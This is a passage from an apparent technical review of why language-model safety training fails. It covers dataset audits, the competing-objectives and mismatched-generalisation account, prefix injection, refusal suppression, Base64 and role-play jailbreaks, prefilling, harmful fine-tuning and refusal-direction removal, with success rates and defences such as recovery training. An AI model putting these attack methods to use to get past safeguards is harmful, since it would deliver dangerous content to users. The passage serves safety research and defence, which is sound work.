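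The auditors then read 4,200 of the replies that the dataset marks as the more harmless of a pair. Only 11.8% were good refusals, which declined on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the other reply in the pair. Only one auditor judged each reply, so the exact shares are uncertain, but good refusals are clearly a small minority.

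Two other audits support the same conclusion, with caveats. *SEAL* (2024) labelled all 160,800 training pairs and found refusals in 4.8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies, so on average the data doesn't favour refusing. This average could hide opposite patterns in the dataset's two parts, since workers probably disliked refusals of ordinary requests and preferred refusals of harmful ones. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of the dataset, with 903 of about 2,300 pairs removed as toxic from one harmlessness subset but only 634 of about 76,000 from the training set, so the rate in one subset doesn't represent the whole dataset.

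Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older base models on this data to see what a model learns from it. They chose models without extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from the dataset. They trained each model with SFT on the preferred replies and then with DPO. They then tested the models on both the unsafe and the safe prompts in XSTest.

| Base model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, full data |
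|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The harmlessness data clearly had an effect, but every model still failed to refuse more than a third of the unsafe prompts, none of which used a jailbreak. The true refusal rates may be lower than measured, because the judge searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and the models had also learned to apologise for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

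Some refusals seem to have depended on single words. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 30% of those that mentioned young people. When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such identity terms, its refusal rate fell from 33.7% to 23.2% on safe prompts and from 61.2% to 49.2% on unsafe ones. A model that relies on particular words will probably miss a harmful request that avoids them, although the auditors didn't test this.

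### A 2026 search for wrong labels

A more recent audit looked for comparisons where the worker's choice was simply wrong. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to find suspicious ones without asking a large model to judge all 160,800. For a comparison i, the Qwen model sees the conversation x_i with both replies and gives a probability to the worker's choice y_i. It then does so again after seeing a similar comparison j with its label. The shift is

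ΔLL(i, j) = log P( y_i | x_j, y_j, x_i ) − log P( y_i | x_i ).

If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the shift is about −1.1, which suggests that the two labels conflict. Song and colleagues averaged the shifts over 15 similar comparisons, adjusted the average for what was normal in that neighbourhood, and flagged the 8,500 most unusual results in either direction. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged result with the neighbour that contradicted it most.

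Gemini confirmed 3,873 records as flawed, including some in which the worker had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. It marked 32.4% of the flagged comparisons as mislabeled, and 14.9% of a random sample. The second figure suggests that many errors lie outside the flagged group, but it relies on a single model to classify labels as wrong. Song and colleagues used three different models as arbitrators on the dataset's separate test set, and all three agreed on only 48% of pairs.

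Correcting the labels made little difference overall. Song and colleagues trained the Qwen model with DPO on the original data and on a corrected version, and its accuracy at ranking the test replies was 68.45% with the original and 68.96% with the corrected version. They didn't measure refusals or jailbreaks. Correcting labels also adds no new kinds of attack to the data, so the corrected version still contains no optimised suffixes or role-play.

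## The 2023 study that named two causes

Anthropic trained its 2022 models on tens of thousands of attacks, but only of a few kinds, and Starling's developers did not explicitly train it against jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why this sort of safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that training gives a model several aims and a prompt can make them conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a model can understand many kinds of prompt that its safety training never covered.

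Wei and colleagues used the two ideas to design attacks, which they tested on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. These were leading commercial models, so not all the results carry over to small ones.

### Competing objectives

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly in pretraining, to follow instructions in fine-tuning, and to refuse harmful requests in safety training. These aims don't conflict on most prompts, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the other two.

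In prefix injection, the user first tells the model to begin its reply with a phrase of eager agreement, then makes a harmful request. The first instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model writes the phrase. A refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text, so pretraining makes the model unlikely to refuse after writing it, even when the request is for help reading a neighbour's messages.

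Refusal suppression forbids apologies, disclaimers and the words that refusals usually contain. This makes the usual openings of a refusal less likely, and once a reply has begun differently, the model tends to continue it. Style injection works similarly. For example, a ban on long words makes it hard for the model to produce the professionally worded refusals it has learned. The "Do Anything Now" prompts combine detailed instructions for playing a character with a fixed opening for each reply.

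Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of the instructions mattered or only the presence of extra text. When they changed the injected phrase to "Hello!", the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules in refusal suppression, so that the prompt encouraged apologies, the rate fell from 25% to zero. Both results support the explanation, but the test had only 32 requests, so 22% is just seven of them. Prefix injection never worked on Claude in either form.

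These attacks all depend on how the reply begins. Later work on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B directly tested how much a refusal depends on its first few words.

### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, is common on the internet, and large models learn to read it. Safety training probably contains no harmful requests written in Base64, so a model may decode the wifi question and answer it because it has never learned to refuse a prompt that looks like that.

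Other disguises include Morse code, translation, simple letter-substitution ciphers such as ROT13, and replacing sensitive words with synonyms or splitting them into pieces. Some attacks in this group don't disguise the request. The user may place it among unrelated tasks (a distractor attack), ask for the reply in an unusual format, or ask for an article like those a particular website would publish.

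The evidence for the Base64 explanation is not clear-cut. When Wei and colleagues encoded the request and also asked for an encoded reply, the attack succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. Encoding only the request succeeded on 9% and 0%, and encoding only the reply on 6% and 3%. They conclude that the encoded request matters more, but the difference for GPT-4 is a single request, and with Claude, encoding only the reply succeeded more often.

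The combination of an encoded request and an encoded reply clearly mattered. If unfamiliar input were the whole explanation, encoding the request alone should have produced most of the effect. Wei and colleagues infer from the effect of encoded replies that the words a model has already written help determine whether it refuses. Prefix injection relies on the same mechanism. The standard example of mismatched generalisation may therefore succeed partly because of competing objectives.

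### Thirty methods on three models

The main test set had 32 harmful requests. Sixteen came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and Wei and colleagues adapted the other 16 from red-teaming conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. The developers had therefore already identified these requests, or ones like them, as harmful. Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, counting the direct request and several control versions. The models always gave their most probable reply. The researchers read the replies themselves and marked each as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear, without grading accuracy.

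| Method (% of 32 requests with a harmful answer) | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prefix injection | 22 | 0 | 28 |
| Refusal suppression | 25 | 16 | 28 |
| Distractor tasks | 44 | 47 | 25 |
| Base64, request and reply | 34 | 38 | 3 |
| AIM, a role-play prompt from a jailbreak site | 75 | 0 | 97 |
| Prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 together | 56 | 66 | 0 |
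| The same with style rules and website content | 94 | 81 | 3 |
| At least one attack succeeds | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of 28 attacks worked. This fairly represents a persistent attacker's chances, but it isn't comparable with the success rate of a single attack.

Wei and colleagues then ran the three strongest attacks on another 317 requests that GPT-4 had written. They kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly, and did not look at them while designing the attacks. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of the requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. Tailoring the attacks to the small set therefore does not explain the high success rates on it.

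Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, which the company's 2022 model still performed. Three of the four role-play prompts from the jailbreak site got nothing harmful from Claude, and the fourth succeeded on 9% of requests. As a side effect of the training, Claude failed to answer a harmless question about a unicorn under two of the four prompts. The training did little against the other methods, some of which worked better on Claude than on GPT-4.

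Combining jailbreak methods can succeed on more requests than trying each one separately. On Claude, Base64 alone succeeded on 12 requests, refusal suppression on five and prefix injection on none, so trying each separately could have succeeded on at most 17. The three together succeeded on 21, so Claude must have resisted each method on its own for at least four of those requests. GPT-4's figures don't show this, because the separate successes add up to more than the combined ones.

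### Whether larger models would be safer

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will solve neither problem. The aims conflict because of what training optimises, whatever the model's size. The objective that Ouyang and colleagues used includes the divergence penalty and a term for predicting pretraining text, so even safety training balances refusals against both. A larger model also gains abilities that its safety training may not cover. For example, GPT-4 could not reliably follow requests written in ROT13, but a later model might.

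"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" suggests teaching values during pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. It also calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it.

The results support this argument only in part. All four role-play prompts from the jailbreak site worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4, and the success rate of one fell from 66% to zero. But GPT-4 had also been through extensive safety training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training. HarmBench found no correlation between size and robustness within model families, which fits the claim that scale alone doesn't help but isn't evidence that scale makes models less robust.

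Lack of ability can make a small model look safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to 3% of the Base64 requests, compared with 34% for GPT-4. But it refused only 6%, and the other 91% of its replies were unclear. It also failed to answer the question about the unicorn in Base64. The attack failed mostly because the model couldn't read the request, rather than because of its safety training.

A tester who records only success or failure would count those garbled replies in the model's favour. The tester can avoid this mistake by also asking a harmless question encoded the same way. If the model can't answer it, a low attack success rate is not evidence that the model refuses harmful requests. The protection that comes from failing to read a cipher also doesn't last, because a newer model of the same size may well read ciphers that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, without having had any more safety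 training.

Competing objectives should carry over to small models more directly. Role-play and refusal suppression only require a model to follow instructions, and developers train every chat model to do that.

### Why the harmful answer stays available

The RLHF objective gives a more formal reason to expect jailbreaks. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use its exact solution to derive DPO:

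π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that no other model does better, rewrite the objective for a single prompt as

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

Training can't change Z(x), and the divergence on the right reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

An exponential is always greater than zero, so if the reference model gives a harmful answer any probability, the best possible model under this objective still gives it some. Preference training therefore suppresses the answer but doesn't remove it.

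How much training lowers the probability of a harmful answer depends on the reward gap, the amount by which the refusal outscores the harmful answer. If those are the only two replies, the odds of the harmful one are its odds in the reference model multiplied by exp(−gap/β). If the reference model gives the harmful answer half the time, β is 0.1, and the gap for the plain request is 0.5, the odds become exp(−5) and the probability falls from 50% to about 0.7%. If a disguised version of the request cuts the gap to 0.1, the odds are exp(−1) and the probability is about 27%. Even the plain request succeeds about once in 150 attempts, which matters if someone can keep asking.

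These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the optimum. The derivation assumes that the response probabilities for each prompt can be set independently, but a real network uses one set of weights for all prompts and trains for a limited time. The formula can still describe prompts outside the training set, because Rafailov and colleagues show that β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) acts as an implied reward for a trained model. A gap of 0.1 on a disguised request then measures how much of what the model learned from plain requests has carried over.

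The formula also explains less when β is small. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and at that value even a gap of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the harmful answer by exp(−100), so it would practically never appear. The penalty alone therefore can't account for successful jailbreaks of such a model. Either the attack removes the gap altogether, or training ended far from the optimum for that kind of prompt.

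### A proof, and a change to the objective

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, tried to prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable under certain assumptions. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as reading a neighbour's messages, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. For a given prompt, the model spreads its probability over n possible replies, of which h are harmful. The attacker wins if the harmful replies have a total probability of at least p, a small threshold.

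The proof needs three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which replies are possible, and the query only changes their probabilities.
- Safety training leaves the model's replies meaningful and doesn't eliminate the harmful ones.
- The attacker can find queries that move the model's probabilities a distance ε towards the harmful replies.

The chance that a jailbreak exists is then at least

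1 − γ_s · ( 1 − Φ( a + ε√(n−1) ) ), with a = ( h − 1 − (n−1)p ) / √( (n−1)p(1−p) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The term γ_s measures how densely the possible trained models cluster in the region beyond the attacker's reach. The bound rises when the attacker is stronger or more of the possible replies are harmful.

γ_s is the term that matters, as an example shows. With 1,001 possible replies, 500 of them harmful, and a threshold of 10%, a is about 42 and Φ is practically 1 even before the attacker does anything, which means that almost every possible way of spreading probability over the replies counts as harmful. But a model that has learned to refuse doesn't spread its probability at random, and the better it has learned, the larger γ_s can be. If γ_s is large enough, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't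 show how well training works in practice, and it assumes much of its conclusion by supposing that attackers can find suitable queries.

The practical proposal is more useful. Su and colleagues point out that the penalty in RLHF holds the model close to a reference model that may itself answer harmful requests. Their version, E-RLHF, changes the penalty for harmful prompts only:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x_s) ).

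Here x_s is a safer version of the prompt x, such as the same request preceded by a sentence asking for an ethical reply. The model in training still sees the original. In the invented example, suppose the added sentence lowers the reference model's probability of a harmful answer from 50% to 10%. The optimal model's probability then falls from 0.7% to about 0.07% for the plain request, and from 27% to about 4% for the disguised one. For this to work, someone or something has to label the prompt as harmful first, and Su and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo for this. Disguised requests outside the training data don't get a safer version.

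They tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using the same public preference data for ordinary DPO and for E-DPO, a DPO version of their method.

| HarmBench attack success rate (%) | SFT only | DPO | E-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 32.25 | 27.50 | 23.50 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 35.50 | 37.15 | 31.05 |
| PAIR | 56.50 | 52.50 | 48.50 |
| AutoDAN | 56.75 | 51.00 | 43.00 |
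| GCG | 59.25 | 53.00 | 47.50 |
| Average of direct request and ten attacks | 44.47 | 42.00 | 36.95 |

The first two columns may be the most informative to compare. Ordinary DPO lowered the average attack success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, and five of the ten attacks became more successful, even though the preference data included conversations meant to teach harmlessness.

E-DPO lowered the average by another five points. It scored 6.6 on MT-Bench, against 6.8 for DPO and 6.3 for SFT alone, so it lost little helpfulness. But the table shows E-DPO's results with the best of the four added sentences that Su and colleagues tried. With the weakest, the average was 41.90, almost the same as for DPO. Giving the ordinary DPO model Mistral's default system prompt lowered its average to 35.80, a larger improvement than E-DPO achieved without a system prompt. E-DPO with the system prompt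 averaged 30.70.

### A combined attack in 2026

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested mismatched generalisation on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With about 20 billion parameters, it is somewhat larger than most small chat models. OpenAI had also trained it to reason about safety before answering and to rank system instructions above those of users. The researchers reasoned that if safety training covers only the patterns in its training data, a model might withstand several known techniques separately but fail when they are combined.

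Their attack combined three elements: a request for a table contrasting harmful and harmless answers, supposedly for teaching; an expert role for the model; and a request that it rate its confidence in its own answer. Their test had ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm, such as malware and fraud.

| Elements used | Categories where the attack succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast table | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
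| Contrast table and expert role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Expert role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Contrast table and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The rise from 14.3% to 71.4% is large, but it amounts to four more categories. Shida and colleagues define the rate as a share of responses, but their table evidently counts categories, and they don't say how many of the ten prompts had to succeed for a category to count. They also report a rate for only one element by itself, so it isn't clear that the model withstood the expert role and the self-rating when each was used alone. Adding the expert role to the strongest pair did not change the rate.

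Shida and colleagues suggest that the combined tasks overload the model and leave it fewer resources for judging safety, but they didn't measure this. Competing objectives could also explain the results, since a teaching purpose and a required format both give the model reasons to comply. The 2023 results from combining methods against Claude are better evidence that methods can work together where each fails alone, although they cover only 32 requests.

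### Do the two causes predict anything?

The two-cause explanation needs tests that it could fail, because it can explain either the success or the failure of a jailbreak after the fact. If a jailbreak works, we can say that the objectives competed because the prompt gave the model a reason to comply, or that the safety training didn't generalise because the prompt looked unusual. If it fails, we can say that the training must have covered it.

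Wei and colleagues passed one such test by using the two ideas to build new attacks. Their best combination of attacks succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4, against 75% for the best prompt from the jailbreak site. But the ideas gave little guidance on which simple attacks would work on which model. Replacing letters with similar-looking symbols disguises a request, as Base64 does, yet it succeeded on 9% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude.

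Mismatched generalisation also implies that training against some attacks should give little protection against others. Claude's resistance to role-play fits this, as do the results in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied harmful text that the user leaves unfinished for the model to continue. After training on three kinds of unfinished prompt, a model became more vulnerable to most of the other kinds. The paper attributes this partly to a conflict between refusing abruptly and continuing the text coherently. That conflict is a case of competing objectives, so the two causes seem to act together here too.

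Safety may generalise poorly for reasons beyond the amount of safety data. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in simulated drone flight and in customer-records work. The models imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. The experiments tested agents carrying out tasks, not chat models facing jailbreaks, so the result is only suggestive.

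A stricter test of whether the two causes are distinct is to look inside the model. If they are, a model under a competing-objectives attack should internally represent the request as harmful and still comply, whereas a model that fails to generalise should not represent it as harmful at all. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using a small network trained on an artificial language. Each input specified operations on a string of symbols, and safety training taught the network to return a blank for unsafe combinations. To imitate mismatched generalisation, they left two operation symbols out of safety training, although each did the same thing as a symbol they included. To imitate competing objectives, they mixed safe and unsafe elements in one input.

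After DPO, the two competing-objectives attacks succeeded 31.5% and 97.2% of the time, and the mismatched-generalization attack fell in between. Under the strongest attacks of both kinds, the network's internal activity resembled its response to safe inputs, so the changes safety training had made to the weights hardly affected these attacks. This suggests that the two causes may make safety training fail in the same way. But Jain and colleagues built both causes into the experiment, so it can't show that real jailbreaks divide into these two kinds.

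Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *HARC* from two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared average activations on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They used the difference at the end of the user's request to measure how strongly the model registers harm, and the difference just before the reply to measure its tendency to refuse. They then applied both measures to successful jailbreaks.

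With a "Do Anything Now" prompt, the signal for harm stayed strong but the signal for refusal was weak, as competing objectives would predict. With an attack that disguises the request as computer code, both signals were weak and the prompt looked much like a harmless one, as mismatched generalisation would predict. PAIR's reworded requests fit neither pattern, because they weakened the signal for harm but activated the one for refusal, and the model still complied. The distinction between the two causes therefore seems to correspond to something real in these models, but the two may not explain every attack.

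Chua and colleagues also trained the models to activate both signals together on harmful requests, which cut the average attack success rate by more than three quarters. They had found that even when a disguised prompt suppresses the signal for harm, the signal returns while the model writes a harmful answer. In the original models, it returned too late to stop the reply.

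## Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B: refusals that rest on the first few words

A model that notices harm only while writing the answer could still stop and refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that two widely used small models, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B (version 1.1), often fail to do so, even though both refuse nearly every plain harmful request. They concluded that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of the models' replies, and called this shallow safety alignment.

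### Comparing the models token by token

Both models refuse in very uniform language. On 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set, Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

Qi and colleagues first tested the effect of a refusal opening alone, using the base models, which have had no safety training. When asked directly, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the researchers started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. "I apologize" alone lowered both to about 14%. People who begin by declining rarely go on to comply, and a base model learns this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to open with a refusal.

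To find out whether the chat models had learned more than that, the researchers looked further into the reply. They paired each instruction x with a harmful answer y, written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k, they gave the chat model and its base model the instruction and the answer so far, and compared their predictions for the next token:

KL( π_chat(·|x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(·|x, y_<k) ).

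Here y_<k stands for the tokens before position k. This is the same kind of divergence that RLHF penalises, computed one token at a time.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat and base models was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. If a user asks how to read a neighbour's messages, for example, the two models' predictions differ greatly for the first word but are mostly similar once the reply has begun to list software.

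This comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem. It picks up every effect of chat training, including changes in tone and layout. Any two models also tend to agree more once a text is under way, because the earlier words limit what can follow. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar decline in the difference between models outside safety. A more direct test is whether the chat model can still refuse after its answer has begun.

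### When the answer has already begun

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply as well as the prompt. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can do this, and some companies' interfaces also allow it.

Qi and colleagues prefilled replies with the first tokens of harmful answers. Without prefilling, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 0% of the instructions and Gemma 7B to 2.1%. With five tokens prefilled, or about four words, Llama's rate rose to 42.1%. It was 51.5% with ten tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Gemma's rate also rose to more than 50%. GPT-4 graded harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only answers graded 5 counted as harmful.

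The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2, y_3, … | x, y_1).

Training can make this product very small by lowering only the first factor. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer 1% of the time and, once it has begun, finishes it 57% of the time. It gives a harmful answer about 0.6% of the time. An attack that raises the 1% to 90% produces harmful answers 51% of the time, without changing how the model continues.

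According to Qi and colleagues, ordinary training does little to lower the chance that a model will continue a harmful answer once it has started one. People who write examples for SFT don't start an answer with harmful instructions and then refuse to continue. In RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces hardly any partly written harmful answers for training to penalise.

Much larger models can have the same weakness. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer.

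Fine-tuning provides further evidence that refusals depend on the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and after six updates to the weights, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Its predictions changed most for the first few tokens. The researchers then repeated the training with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. With this penalty, Llama's final rate was 4.6% instead of 88.9%, and Gemma's was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. Applying the weak penalty to every token left Llama's rate at 86.2%, so the protection came from the strong penalty on the first five tokens.

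A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use such a penalty. The penalty doesn't protect against someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can fine-tune the model without it.

### Training a model to recover

If a model's training data contains no harmful answers that turn into refusals, one remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues built what they call safety recovery examples, in which a reply starts to comply and then abruptly declines. For the question about the neighbour, the reply might list one piece of software and then break off to say that the model can't help. Such replies read oddly, which is partly why they don't appear in ordinary training data.

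They collected 256 harmful instructions, mostly from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and gave each one a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They then trained Llama 2 7B Chat further to minimise

α · E[ −log π(r | x, h_≤k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ].

The first term teaches the model to refuse after seeing the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term trains the model on harmless instructions x′ with its own earlier answers y′, so its ordinary behaviour changes as little as possible. The weight α was 0.2.

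| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success rate before (%) | Success rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The sampling attack generates answers under many settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and keeps the most harmful answer. The GCG figures average the three most successful of ten runs, because the attack sometimes fails to find a working suffix.

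The large drop for prefilling is the least surprising result because, although the test instructions were new, training had covered openings of up to 100 tokens and the longest one in the test had 40. The drops for GCG and varied sampling are better evidence for the explanation, since the recovery examples contained neither attack. GCG relies on a compliant opening, so it should work less well against a model that can still refuse after one. GCG still succeeded nearly one time in five, which suggests that either the recovery training was incomplete or the suffixes do more than change the opening.

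The retrained model lost little general helpfulness. In AlpacaEval's comparisons with an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That test wouldn't show whether the model also cuts off harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

The remedy was also only a partial defence, since fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples still raised the retrained model's rate to 55.2%. Qi and colleagues could add their recovery examples only to a finished model, because Meta had not released its safety training data, and they didn't retrain Gemma. They acknowledge that attackers might adapt. Training on recovery examples is in effect adversarial training against one kind of attack, and an attacker who knew about it could look for prompts that keep the model from recovering.

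### Why later tokens change less

Bach and colleagues propose that the cause is instead the training loss, which for a language model is a sum over token positions. They argue that early positions get a stronger training signal because early tokens influence every later prediction, while a late token contributes only to its own. Safety training would then be incomplete towards the end of a reply even if the data covered that part.

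One way to find the undertrained places is to count "base-favoured tokens", those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. These turned out to be mostly punctuation, formatting and common words rather than harmful content. But base-favoured tokens don't necessarily indicate incomplete training. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so whenever the two models differ, some tokens must be base-favoured, including any harmful word that safety training has successfully made less likely. In harmful contexts the count was about 45 at the start of the reply and 35 later on, although training had changed the model most at the start.

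The intervention is more persuasive than the measure. At each step, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens favoured by the base model in Llama 3.1 8B, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This moves the reply further from what the base model would produce. Prefilling with four tokens then succeeded 0.2% of the time instead of 47.5%. The score on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 66.8%.

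This method needs both models in memory, so Bach and colleagues also trained a similar effect into the weights. The next table shows results for stronger prefilling attacks, which used longer openings.

| Model | Prefilling success before (%) | Prefilling success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
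| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1 | 16.4 |

The three newer models were far more vulnerable than Llama 2 to begin with, so the weakness had not gone away by 2025. Llama 2's rate of 23.0% is well below the 42% to 57% that Qi and colleagues measured. The two teams used different requests and openings, and Qi and colleagues left out the system prompt because omitting it usually makes the attack more successful. A prefilling rate therefore means little without those details.

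Qwen 3 gave harmful answers to 369 of 384 prefilled requests. In 136 of those answers it also reasoned explicitly about safety, usually after writing something harmful, so it could evidently recognise the problem and still answer harmfully.

In the same experiments, training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama 2 to 0.8%, almost as low as with the new method. At least for this model, the lack of such examples in ordinary training looks like a larger cause than weak training signals. If weak signals were the main obstacle, a few hundred examples would probably not have been enough.

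How training is organised may also matter. DPO shows the model a complete rejected reply, so in principle it can make harmful text less likely throughout. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe replies about three times as much in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models trained in stages also withstood prefilling better.

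### A direction for refusal

The experiments so far study the text the model produces. Other research examines its activations, the lists of numbers each layer uses to represent each token. A direction is a particular pattern in these numbers, and researchers can measure how strongly an activation contains it.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern of this kind behind refusals. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activations between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, just before the model picks its first word. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, r, is a candidate for what the model represents when it is about to refuse.

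A difference between averages could be a by-product of refusal rather than part of its cause, so they intervened on it. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, then

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

removes it from an activation x and leaves everything else in place. With two numbers instead of thousands, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench. Without the direction, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

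The researchers report that removing the direction had minimal effect on the models' other abilities and that their text stayed coherent. If the removal had damaged the models in general, it would not show that the direction is specific to refusal. Anyone who has an open model's weights can make the change permanent without further training or harmful examples.

A single direction accounts for refusal more completely in some models than in others. After its removal, Qwen 7B Chat complied with 79.2% of a set of HarmBench requests, compared with 7.0% when asked directly in the original benchmark. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 22.6% when it had its default system prompt and 79.9% when it didn't. Meta's prompt contains safety guidelines, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests its content doesn't fully explain the difference. When the system prompt is present, some of Llama's refusals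 apparently persist without this direction.

The refusal direction fits well with shallow alignment. If a model's response is set towards refusal or compliance just before its first word, and rarely changes course afterwards, the model is vulnerable to anything that alters the outcome at that point. GCG suffixes seem to work this way. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises Arditi and colleagues' finding that the suffixes suppress the refusal direction and redirect the attention of parts of the model that contribute to it.

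### More than one direction

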